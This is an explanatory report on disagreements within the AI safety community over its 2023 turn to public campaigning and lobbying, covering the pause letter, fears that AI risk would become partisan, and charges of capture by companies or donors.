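# Objections within the AI safety community to its 2023 turn to public advocacy

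## From private caution to public campaigning, 2022 to 2023

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and organisers who work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Their main worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For most of its history, the community did research and gave private advice, much of it to the companies that build AI. In the advocacy turn of 2023, part of the community went public. Its members published open letters, protested outside offices and asked lawmakers for specific laws.

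Many people who shared the campaigners' worry about AI thought the turn to public advocacy was a mistake, or that campaigners were going about it badly. Some feared that AI risk would become a partisan issue, or that advocates would look like agents of the AI companies or of their own donors. Others expected hasty proposals to become bad law, or expected the campaigning to offend machine-learning researchers, whose help the community needed. Some thought a pause in AI development, the campaigners' best-known demand, would make the world less safe.

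The turn to public advocacy included both public campaigning and direct lobbying, and people often approved of one but not the other. Public campaigning means open letters, protests, media work and other efforts to influence public opinion. Direct lobbying means meeting lawmakers and their staff to ask for particular policies, whether or not this legally counts as lobbying.

### Why the community had kept quiet

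The caution came partly from fear of embarrassment. In the discussion under Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023, one participant recalled that before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people in the field believed they would look crazy if they talked to policymakers about extinction. The participant was unsure how true this belief had ever been. Another commenter's explanation was that people who studied AI governance had very few requests to make of governments. One commenter knew of somebody who was gaining influence in government but left for research because the field could not tell them what to use that influence for.

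Much of the community also came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the movement had a long history of working with companies and regulators, and much less confidence in its ability to run protests, advertisements and campaigns.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Grace (2022) argued that people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI almost without thinking about it. By slowing, she meant less progress overall, a shift of effort from dangerous work to safer work, or a halt to some kinds of system until people could be confident in them. She guessed that some such effort was probably worthwhile, but said that she could go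 either way on any particular measure. She held more firmly that there was a double standard, because people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a bad one.

Grace had been collecting the reasons that people gave her, and took several from an earlier post by Alexander. The main ones were these:

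- A slowdown would mostly bind the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would get there first.
- Coordination with the whole world is too hard.
- Agitating against AI progress betrays the researchers who build AI, many of whom are friends of the safety community and whose friendship is useful.
- Delay is futile, because it buys a few years at most.
- Nobody can convince even AI professors of the risk, let alone the public.
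- Fast progress may be safer, since it may also be smoother, and safety research may work best shortly before the dangerous systems arrive.
- Advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it adds.
- Regulators do not understand the technology and would regulate it badly.

She suspected that less respectable motives lay behind the arguments. Some people, she thought, hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. Others hated being on the side of the Luddites, disliked conflict, or associated "slow down AI" with sabotage. She agreed with another forum writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject.

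This list already contains most of the objections raised in 2023. It leaves out the fears about party politics and capture, which makes sense because those fears concern a campaign, and there was hardly any campaign in December 2022.

Grace answered most of the reasons. She thought that ignorant regulation would still slow things down and that asking for caution betrays nobody. She also argued that restraint is not unusual. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide, and hardly any country pursues human cloning, apparently without an explicit agreement to refrain.

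Grace gave the arms race the most attention. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes ten units from the other. So a player who builds alone gains nine, two players who both build lose one each, and a player who abstains while the other builds loses ten. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. But if any building at all carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, with a loss of ten units for each player, building alone brings an expected loss of one, and the best policy is to do whatever the other player does. On these payoffs, building is no longer always the better choice once the chance of ruin passes 45 percent, and above 90 percent it is never worth it. Grace says she made the numbers up, and extinction is presumably more than ten times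 as bad as paying for a research programme. If extinction meant a loss of a thousand units, the 45 percent threshold would fall to below 1 percent.

The model shows that "we are in a race" is a conclusion that depends on how likely ruin is and on whether the rival also sees the danger. It does not prove that a slowdown would work. People who thought ruin fairly unlikely, or that China would never see the danger, could accept all of Grace's game theory and still want to race.

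The essay is weaker as evidence about the community. Grace was reporting conversations, and she warned that she had only one person's view and that things might be different in Washington. Still, later accounts from people who did go to Washington fit hers fairly well.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The public phase began on 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside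 experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

In this debate, a pause usually means a halt, by law or agreement, to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. Most proposals set the limit with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested such a threshold to define "more powerful than GPT-4". The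 institute conceded there that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped that the pause would get the companies to coordinate and would build political will for the rest.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute had written the letter in consultation with the heads of several non-profits and two of the most prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed it. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, and the heads of two AI companies, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability, according to *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. There were more than 30,000 by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*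 (2023).

The number of signatures is an imperfect measure of support for the letter. Pranksters added false names in the first days, after somebody shared the letter before its embargo ended, and the institute acknowledged that not all the real signatories fully agreed with it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of a debate that September could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, though many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander's explanation was that it was a "watered-down compromise" which people signed to support a stronger or more specific position. If he is right, the thirty thousand signatures show widespread alarm but little agreement about what to do.

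On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter text, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It asked for no particular policy. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

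Akash Wasil, who worked at the center and had helped to draft the sentence, was by then in Washington. He had cold-emailed congressional offices, and in May and June he held somewhere between 50 and 70 meetings with their staff. This seems to have been the first large round of such meetings. Wasil had asked people in AI governance about it beforehand, and the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He expected ridicule but mostly met curiosity. Staffers asked him what a large language model was, how to regulate without losing to China, and whether he had a draft bill, which he did not. About one office in ten was thinking of legislating. By his estimate, only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help much, three of them Democrats and one a Republican. He also cautioned that the staffers' friendliness was weak evidence of support,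 since they are supposed to be kind to visitors.

In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutchman, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, according to the group's *About Us* page. He took the name from the pause letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). At its first protest, outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May, the group asked governments for a summit on the risks of AI and a pause until the world was ready (PauseAI, 2023).

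The Center for AI Policy set out to lobby Congress instead. Thomas Larsen, its chief executive, announced it on 28 August in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023). He and his colleagues had a draft law for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The law would also make developers strictly liable for extreme harm. They observed that many organisations were building up influence to use later, whereas they meant to lobby at once and tell lawmakers openly that the risk of extinction was their reason. Older groups were also moving towards lobbying. According to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, the Center for AI Safety had registered its first federal lobbyist by October and had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had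 by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to pause AI. The posts, collected as *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, remain the fullest public record of the objections.

President Biden then signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. PauseAI had wanted a summit and got one, whether or not its protests helped bring it about. There was still no pause, and PauseAI members demonstrated outside the summit.

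### The demand, the method and the timing

Saying that someone "opposed the campaign" in 2023 is vague, because there were at least three things to oppose: the demand for a pause, the method (protests, media work or lobbying), and the timing.

In his contribution to the Forum debate, Matthew Barnett objected to the demand for a pause. He argued that a pause might be hard to end, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. According to Astral Codex Ten, he saw this as a strong argument against most forms of pause but was willing to consider a licensing system for AI, which would look much like ordinary regulation.

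In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Stephen Clare (2023) objects to the politics of calling for a pause while conceding much of the campaigners' case. He opens with opponents of housebuilding, who seldom say that they are against houses. They say that they want houses to be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which is hard to argue with. The comparison seems to favour asking for conditions on AI over asking for a stop.

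In *How to think about slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman (2023) focused on when a slowdown would happen and who would take part. He thought slowing all dangerous AI together would be great, with negligible downside. But he thought it would be bad for one leading, safety-conscious laboratory to slow down now, alone, partly because this would hardly delay dangerous AI. He added that some kinds of slowing make a later slowdown more likely and others make it less likely. Such concerns led some people to prefer a conditional pause, which would begin only if a model showed specified dangerous abilities or lacked specified protections.

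None of these three argued that AI companies should be left to do as they liked. The campaigners also differed among themselves. The Center for AI Policy lobbied hard, but its draft law would have created an emergency power to stop frontier development rather than ordering an immediate stop.

Keeping the three apart also matters when judging the objections afterwards. If support for AI regulation had split along party lines by 2026, that would support those who disliked the method, but it would be almost no evidence about whether a six-month pause in 2023 would have been dangerous.

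### Who counts as an insider

Akash and hath offer a workable definition of the community as people who work on AI safety because they want to avert existential risk or a society-wide catastrophe. Many call themselves effective altruists, and many do not. Membership depends on motive rather than employer, so a worried employee of an AI company is an insider. One such employee, writing as AnonResearcherMajorAILab, argued for conditional pauses in the September debate. Critics who regarded extinction as a fantasy or a distraction from present harms are outsiders, and they are relevant here only where an insider predicted what they would say.

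Alexander wrote that everyone in the Forum debate thought AI was dangerous. But David Manheim, who took part, was very surprised to meet opposition to the claim that AI might be unsafe at all. It came largely from people who expected AI systems to be aligned by default, meaning that the systems would pursue the goals their makers intend without anyone enforcing it. This report includes them because they were arguing inside the community and on its terms, though they understandably saw little use in a pause.

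Much of the dissent was private. Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most said that meeting congressional staff seemed important, neglected and confusing. Several encouraged him, but one, whom he describes as fairly prominent, explicitly told him not to do it. Rumours later spread that he had acted on his own, without regard for others. He came to wish that he had circulated a document explaining his reasoning and naming the people he had consulted.

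Wasil went anyway, so that objection was overridden, meaning that a campaigner knew of it and carried on. An objection is heeded when campaigners change a demand, a message, a messenger or a date, and the record links the change to the objection. Private objections are hard to classify this way. Wasil, who ignored the advice, wrote the account himself, and he neither names the prominent person nor gives that person's reasons. Anyone who was talked out of a similar trip had much less reason to write about it.

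## The objection that campaigning would make AI risk a partisan issue

The worry that AI risk would become a partisan issue predates the campaigns of 2023. In early 2020, just after Andrew Yang dropped out of the Democratic presidential primaries, people in the community were asking whether it would have done harm if he had won. They reasoned that if the Democratic nominee had warned about AI, Donald Trump might have taken the opposite position, and his supporters would have followed him.

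The general fear is of partisan polarization, the process by which support for a policy comes to follow party membership. Applied to the advocacy turn, the argument has four steps:

1. Laws that do much about AI risk need support from both American parties, because one party can rarely pass them alone and has to hand over power sooner or later.
2. Public campaigning makes AI risk a more prominent issue.
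3. Politicians and voters divide by party over prominent issues.
4. The party that ends up on the other side blocks new laws and repeals existing ones.

Hardly anyone would dispute the second step, since prominence is what campaigners want. The argument depends mainly on the first and third. It also depends on the unstated assumption that campaigning would turn out worse than not campaigning. Someone who expects AI to become a big public issue anyway could accept all four steps and still see little reason to keep quiet.

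How long the laws have to last also matters. A law that must work for thirty years has to survive several changes of government. But someone who expects dangerous systems by 2028 should care less about durability and more about persuading whichever party is in office now.

### How an issue becomes partisan

People in the community have understood the third step in two ways. The simpler view is that each party opposes whatever its rival takes up, so a lot depends on who speaks first. The worry about Yang relied on this view.

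The objection doesn't specify which party will take which side, so people added to it. Some borrowed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that causes based on caring for others tend to go to the left. Big business is more of a Republican interest, so climate activists would end up with the Democrats and oil companies with the Republicans. The fit is imperfect, because environmentalists also appeal to purity, which Haidt's account would place on the right. Others thought of parties as coalitions. A group that joins one gets help with its own cause in return for helping with everyone else's, and joining is much easier than building a coalition from nothing. The group's opponents then have a good reason to join the other party.

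The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer the second picture. They argue that for long periods a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles an issue in technical terms, and policy changes in small steps. Then a crisis, a new moral framing in the media or a social movement pushes the issue into open political conflict, where policy can change suddenly and for ideological reasons.

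Gun control fits this pattern. Before the 1980s, policymakers and experts mostly discussed it as a matter of crime prevention and public safety. At its 1977 convention, known as the "Revolt at Cincinnati", the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun control later became a question of party and identity. Some states let people carry guns without a permit, while others expanded background checks and passed red-flag laws, which allow courts to take guns from people who seem dangerous.

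These explanations lead to different advice. If parties simply oppose each other, advocates can campaign as loudly as they like, provided they recruit champions in both parties at about the same time. If an issue becomes partisan when it leaves the small circle, even a carefully bipartisan campaign is risky. But in the gun case, opponents of regulation broke up the circle, and restraint by gun-control advocates probably would not have stopped them. A bad enough accident could break up the circle in AI policy even if nobody campaigned.

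Polarization is also a matter of degree. Gun control is a polarized issue, yet many people in both parties support keeping guns away from anyone under a domestic-violence restraining order. Some AI measures might likewise keep support in both parties even if the wider debate became polarized. This is less reassuring to people who think survival requires a lot of regulation.

### The argument over Glenn Beck

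In mid-2023 a LessWrong user proposed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person to argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, should go on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme. The post, *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck*, described Beck as the only popular mainstream news host who took AI safety seriously. Within a month Beck had made two hour-long segments on the subject, including an interview with the AI ethicist Tristan Harris, and had discussed extinction without apparent disbelief. He seemed to support a pause by the United States alone, on national security grounds. Beck also said that people like Geoffrey Hinton had declined interviews with him for political reasons. If that is true, some prominent figures were already acting on the polarization objection.

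Several commenters opposed the idea. One guessed that it would be "quite harmful in expectation" because AI safety would become "red-tribe-coded", or seen as a conservative cause. Another said that liberals and progressives dominate almost all American institutions and would then take the subject less seriously. A more tactical suggestion was to brief Beck privately and hold off on any public appearance until the issue seemed to be drifting to the left.

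One commenter made the most sweeping objection, that no cause can have the support of both major parties at once. The commenter argued that AI safety needs the government to act against an industry's wishes, and that the left is better at getting the government to act. On this view, advocates should want the left on their side, and any support they won on the right would lose them support on the left. Others offered hostility to China and support for Ukraine as counterexamples. Someone immediately disputed the Ukraine example, but hostility to China is a reasonable counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim about every cause.

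Supporters of the appearance thought that going only on "neutral" programmes would itself make AI risk a partisan issue, because conservatives would never hear the case from someone on their own side. One person expected a scientist with a non-partisan idea to be more welcome on the liberal channel MSNBC after appearing on Fox News. Another said that "AI safety" in the sense of preventing algorithms from discriminating by race was already a liberal cause, but that in the sense of preventing human extinction it belonged to neither side.

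One of the opponents later changed their mind. In July 2025 another user asked whether the objection still held, since AI safety now seemed slightly more likely to become a liberal, or at least anti-Trump, cause. The opponent replied that going on Beck's programme was now a great idea, that they had already done it, and that they had probably been wrong in 2023. The opponent may have been Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, but this is a guess from the timing. Blaze Media's *'Permanent dystopia'* (2025) records that he appeared on the programme that April and told Beck that AI companies were in a "reckless race" to build systems they did not know how to control.

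The people in the thread who worried about polarization were right that AI safety could become associated with a party, but several of them expected the wrong party. Avoiding conservative media would have done little to keep AI safety from becoming a liberal cause.

### Whether partisanship would be so bad

Some people had argued well before 2023 that a partisan cause can still succeed, because plenty of major policy comes from one party. In their view, a party that adopts a cause can pass laws when it has a majority. When it does not, it can still help through small bureaucratic steps and work outside government, and philanthropists can carry on regardless, as they have on abortion and the environment. They thought a bipartisan idea was more agreeable but also easier to ignore. They would still have preferred neutrality, other things being equal, but they suspected that their colleagues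 disliked partisanship less out of shrewd political calculation than because they did not want political quarrels in their own surroundings.

More recently, a commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* used a version of this argument to recommend an outright alliance with the left. The essay's main advice is that people with public roles in AI safety should stop commenting on other issues, such as housing and the Middle East. The commenter replied that much of the left already wanted to restrict AI, whereas the right's enthusiasm for beating China mostly intensified the arms race. The commenter also thought the community's aversion to the left had done real damage, because people without a left-wing suspicion of the profit motive had gone to work at AI companies and ended up enabling them.

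The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work, which is a poor basis for an alliance with people who think it might end the world. The essayist also argued that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028, so if dangerous systems might arrive before then, advocates needed Republicans, whatever they thought of the party. This reply uses short timelines to argue against the pro-partisan position, but in 2023, with a Democrat in the White House, the same reasoning would have favoured working with Democrats.

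*The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a lifelong campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions, who so had no personal reason to avoid the left. The campaigner still thought that a left-right split was almost inevitable and would mean "a lot of trouble". The post suggests ways to interest right-wingers in AI safety, though the campaigner refused to pretend to be a conservative.

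Others go further and expect AI to be partisan by 2028, largely regardless of what the community does, because it will matter too much to stay out of elections and because American parties and their primaries turn important issues into party issues. This answers only half of the objection. Even if polarization is inevitable, the years before it are valuable, and a campaign that makes AI prominent may shorten that period. One person who reasons this way wants to delay the issue's prominence and pass useful bills through "Secret Congress", a name for the bipartisan work that legislators do when the public is not paying attention.

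A more modest reply seems harder to reject. The fear of polarization is a reason to avoid campaigning through one party, but a much weaker reason to avoid campaigning through both. It therefore cannot justify doing nothing, at least if parties react to each other.

### The comparison with environmentalism

Both sides repeatedly cite the environmental movement, which had broad support in the United States and then lost it among Republicans. In his 2024 report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, Jeffrey Heninger studied how this happened. He presents the polling data in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, the first of four posts taken from the report.

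The party gap on the environment is large even by American standards. In 2023 the polling company Gallup reported on 24 issues, and two questions tied for the widest gap: whether protecting the environment should have priority over energy development, and whether the government should make sure that everyone has healthcare. Three of the five widest gaps concerned the environment. The same year, the Pew Research Center asked which of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Democrats and Republicans differed by 47 percentage points on protecting the environment and by 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on the next most divisive policy.

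Climate change is less partisan in other advanced economies. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 of them, including the United States, how much they would change the way they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as wide in the United States as anywhere else, and there was no significant gap in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. General partisanship does not seem to explain the difference. France and South Korea have levels of partisan conflict similar to America's, and across the 14 countries Heninger could compare, he found no correlation between general partisanship and partisanship about the environment.

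The history of the partisan gap on the environment is the most useful part for the argument about AI. In most years between 1974 and 2012, the General Social Survey asked thousands of Americans whether the country spent too little on the environment. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say yes. Support for more spending then rose in both parties during the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. In the 1990s and 2000s, Democratic support stayed roughly constant while Republican support fell sharply. Gallup's figures on similar questions start in 1997, when the gap was 15 points, and by 2021 it had grown to more than 50.

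These dates count against the claim that campaigning polarizes an issue by making it prominent. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* recounts that Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962 and activists held the first Earth Day in 1970. New groups formed, including Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club gained members, and environmental organisations became more active in Washington and in elections. Environmentalists had been campaigning prominently for about two decades when the party gap closed. Prominence may have been necessary for the later split, but it was not sufficient.

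Heninger attributes the partisan split over the environment to the choices and alliances that particular people made. He blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but he focuses on environmentalists because other activists can learn from what they did. He notes that the Republican Party's general principles, such as small government and social conservatism, hardly changed between the 1980s and the 2000s, so ideology alone cannot explain why it turned against the environment. The movement's shift in attention from local pollution to climate change, which is easier to divide people over, explains part of the split, but other environmental issues have also become more partisan since 1990.

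Heninger then asks whether partisanship at least helped the movement, and AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* concludes that it did not. As partisanship rose, public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and executive action went back and forth. This is the best available evidence against the view that a partisan cause can do well, but it is a correlation. Heninger notes that support for government spending in general fell in the early 1990s, which might explain some of the decline in support for environmental spending.

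Other members of the community have questioned parts of the study. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* asks whether the environmentalists' alleged mistakes were sensible gambles that failed. It also notes that the study does not discuss a broader hostility to science and academia among Republicans, which could have made the environment a partisan issue whatever environmentalists did. AI safety advocates who rely on scientists' authority would face the same hostility.

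Some go further and doubt that polarization has made much difference to climate policy. They say that most countries treat climate change as a bipartisan matter and that practical difficulties have slowed progress more than party politics has. Others think the climate problem turned out to be easier than people feared and needed less from governments. If AI companies could make their systems safe cheaply, they might do so without being forced to, and a hostile party would not matter much. It would matter a great deal if safety were expensive enough to need laws. Most people who wanted a pause thought it was, so they had more reason than others to worry about polarization.

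Writers also draw different lessons from the comparison. Heninger thinks that environmentalism could have stayed bipartisan and that AI safety still can, if advocates cast a wide net and include people culturally unlike themselves. In 2024 he compared the movement to environmentalism in the 1960s, with a mostly undecided public, but warned against relying too much on one case. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* is more pessimistic. It points out that climate activists had as universal a message as possible, and that industries whose profits were at stake still spent decades tying the issue to the left. The essay expects that opponents will always try to upset bipartisanship, and recommends that advocates cultivate champions in both parties and make endorsements only over AI safety itself. It also claims that activists made matters worse by commenting on every fashionable cause, but offers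 no polling data to support this.

One of the essay's readers thought the whole discussion relied too heavily on recent American news. In Britain, for example, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK are split roughly evenly on climate action. The reader suggested that AI safety might instead divide nationalists from internationalists.

### What happened to AI policy

AI safety had factions by June 2024, but the headline of Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) is a little misleading. The factions were in a long-running quarrel within Silicon Valley over how fast to build AI. The immediate trigger was the departure of the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was supposed to limit the harm from advanced AI. Nearly everyone claimed to support "AI safety", but they meant different things by it.

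The clearest party reversal came when the presidency changed hands. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required, among other things, that companies training models above a compute threshold report their safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a second order directing agencies to find and remove other requirements on AI, according to Retina Media's *Make AI Unsafe Again* (2025). This fits the fourth step of the argument. But a president can rescind a predecessor's order with a signature, so the episode is better evidence that executive orders are easy to undo than that Republicans had become implacably opposed to AI safety.

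Later events looked more like real hostility. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July, Trump presented his AI plan and signed another order at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025) judged in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that the agenda favoured industry and left ethics and safety behind.

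Yet Republicans were divided. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported that a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation made even some people on the right nervous in 2025. The discussion under *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who had expressed serious concern about AI. Trump had called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. On the other side, Bernie Sanders had become one of the most prominent politicians to speak about existential risk, though much of the left was more concerned with present harms.

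The administration's position then softened. About a year after Vance's speech, Platformer reported that officials were reconsidering their contempt for AI safety because of a new frontier model. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but people in the community noticed the change too. One of them attributed it to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, and complained that the administration was restricting the release of models when it should have worried more about their use inside the companies. The same person said that nearly every faction could support the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. If opposition to AI safety had become part of Republican identity, as opposition to environmental regulation did, a single model should not have changed the administration's position so easily.

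All of this concerns politicians, and voters may have behaved differently. In the Beck thread, one commenter cited a 2022 Pew survey as evidence that concern about AI was bipartisan, but added that this meant general concern rather than concern about extinction. The caution is sensible, since voters can fear for their jobs or dislike deepfakes without having any view on superintelligence. A convincing test would follow the General Social Survey's example and ask supporters of both parties the same question about the same policy before and after the campaign. A party gap in a single year would not show that the campaign had caused it, because the gap might have existed beforehand.

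Some hostility has targeted the community itself. During his second term, Trump attacked effective altruism on social media. In *Geoffrey Miller's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant reported that thousands of influential people who had never heard of the movement were now repeating that it was "un-American" and a "degenerate cult". Another thought the attack was less serious than the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. They reasoned that Trump constantly says wild things, but still expected the attack to increase the polarization of AI safety. People can dislike effective altruists and still want AI regulated, but advocates known mainly as effective altruists would have a harder time with Republicans.

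In September 2025 Miller tried to reach conservatives directly with a speech about AI risk at the National Conservatism conference, which he published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong user, had expected to like it because he thought appealing to conservatives in their own language was a laudable aim. But he objected that much of the speech demonized the people who build AI instead of looking for common ground. An advocate who adapts the message to each audience may win one group by insulting another, a risk of bipartisan outreach that the 2023 discussion mostly overlooked. Here the people insulted included some whose cooperation the safety community needs.

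### Whether the campaign caused the division

The campaign is hard to blame, mainly because an election came between the pause letter and the revocation of Biden's order. Republicans already disliked regulation and wanted to undo what Biden had done, and they would have had both motives even if nobody had written an open letter.

Some people in the community still blame advocates, but for a reason that has little to do with public campaigning. They say that advocates took technical proposals to whoever was in power, which happened to be the Biden administration, and that Republicans turned against ideas that had been fairly neutral simply because the administration adopted some of them. If they are right, the damage came from quiet work with officials, which many critics of campaigning had preferred. The pause letter, whose signatories included both Elon Musk and Andrew Yang, was not obviously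 Democratic.

A former lobbyist for the Center for AI Policy accepted part of this explanation. In the lobbyist's experience, Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks even in 2025, and were waiting to learn the new administration's position. The lobbyist had advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, but an executive order cannot have sponsors. Biden's order also required companies to report worrying test results but did not stop them from releasing the model afterwards, so advocates would still have needed legislation from the lawmakers they had bypassed.

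Defenders of the order could fairly answer that hardly anyone expected Congress to act soon and that time seemed short. The order drew attention to safety testing, made regulating the training of models a more respectable topic, and gave companies a reason to fix problems they would otherwise have to report. Whether it was worth the Republican reaction depends on how strong and lasting that reaction was, and the change of mood in 2026 suggests it was weaker than it looked a year earlier.

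The AI industry is the other possible cause. In the 2020 discussion about Yang, people took comfort that AI companies, unlike oil companies, publicly acknowledged the dangers of their product. Someone suggested at the time that the companies might have co-opted the more optimistic safety researchers and frightened the rest into silence. By 2025 AI companies had much more to lose from regulation, and the government was eager to help them. Goldman's description of Trump's agenda as a win for Silicon Valley fits this explanation, but it does not show that the companies' lobbying produced the agenda. The administration's wish to beat China might have led to much the same policy.

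Vance's speech in Paris shows that Republicans could distrust AI safety without caring much about which Democrats supported it. He warned that excessive regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that AI companies were asking for regulation to crush future competitors.

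## The objection that advocates would look captured by companies or donors

Vance was alleging regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain, when he suggested that AI companies wanted regulation to crush future competitors. Critics had been saying this since 2023, often adding that a rich donor who feared extinction was placing his people in government. Some members of the AI safety community worried that advocates would lose the trust of lawmakers and the public because of these accusations, whether or not they were true.

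This section calls the charge about companies the protectionism charge and the one about donors the infiltration charge. People tend to conflate them, partly because the donor in question had invested in an AI company. But they need different evidence, and a good answer to one can fail to answer the other.

### What would have to be true

The protectionism charge is that safety rules such as licensing shield large AI companies from competition. This is true only if the rules burden smaller rivals more than the leaders, or keep them out altogether. It is capture only if the companies also shaped the rules, because a law can favour large firms that never asked for it. Lobbying alone doesn't prove capture either, since a firm can lobby for a law that doesn't benefit it. One could test for capture by comparing what companies request in private with what they say in public, checking whether drafts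 of a bill moved towards their wording, and seeing whether new competitors keep appearing once the law is in force. In 2023 the United States had no licensing law for frontier AI to examine.

The infiltration charge holds only if the donor influences who gets the staff jobs, those people influence policy, and they move it in a direction the officials they work for would not otherwise have taken. The donor need not profit, since someone who sincerely fears extinction and never earns a cent can still buy more influence than other citizens have. Nobody seems to have tried the best test, which would compare congressional offices that took donor-funded staff with similar offices that did not, before and after the staff arrived. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because an office that wants an AI specialist is probably already interested in AI.

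The insiders' objection requires only that the accusation be plausible enough for journalists to print and opponents to repeat, even if both charges are false.

### Warnings from inside the community

Mikhail Samin (2023), in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, wanted advocates to explain the risk of extinction from the start. His larger worry was about badly aimed laws, but he also addressed advocates who kept quiet about extinction and proposed rules on other dangers, such as bioweapons, hoping to earn a reputation as experts before raising their real concern. Samin wrote that such a plan is bad if it stops working when politicians read a New York Times article about Luddites infiltrating political elites because they fear the Terminator. One commenter thought the worry about seeming dishonest was unrealistic, since people in public life constantly say things out of loyalty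 to their side. Samin later noted that the post no longer fully represented his views.

The test is useful because it rules out concealed influence but allows open influence. The Center for AI Policy would have passed easily, since it told lawmakers that it was lobbying because of extinction risk.

Holly Elmore, an advocate of a pause, worried about a different kind of capture. A participant in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported her view that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing influence with AI companies. If she was right, the companies were limiting what the safety community asked for without needing to lobby.

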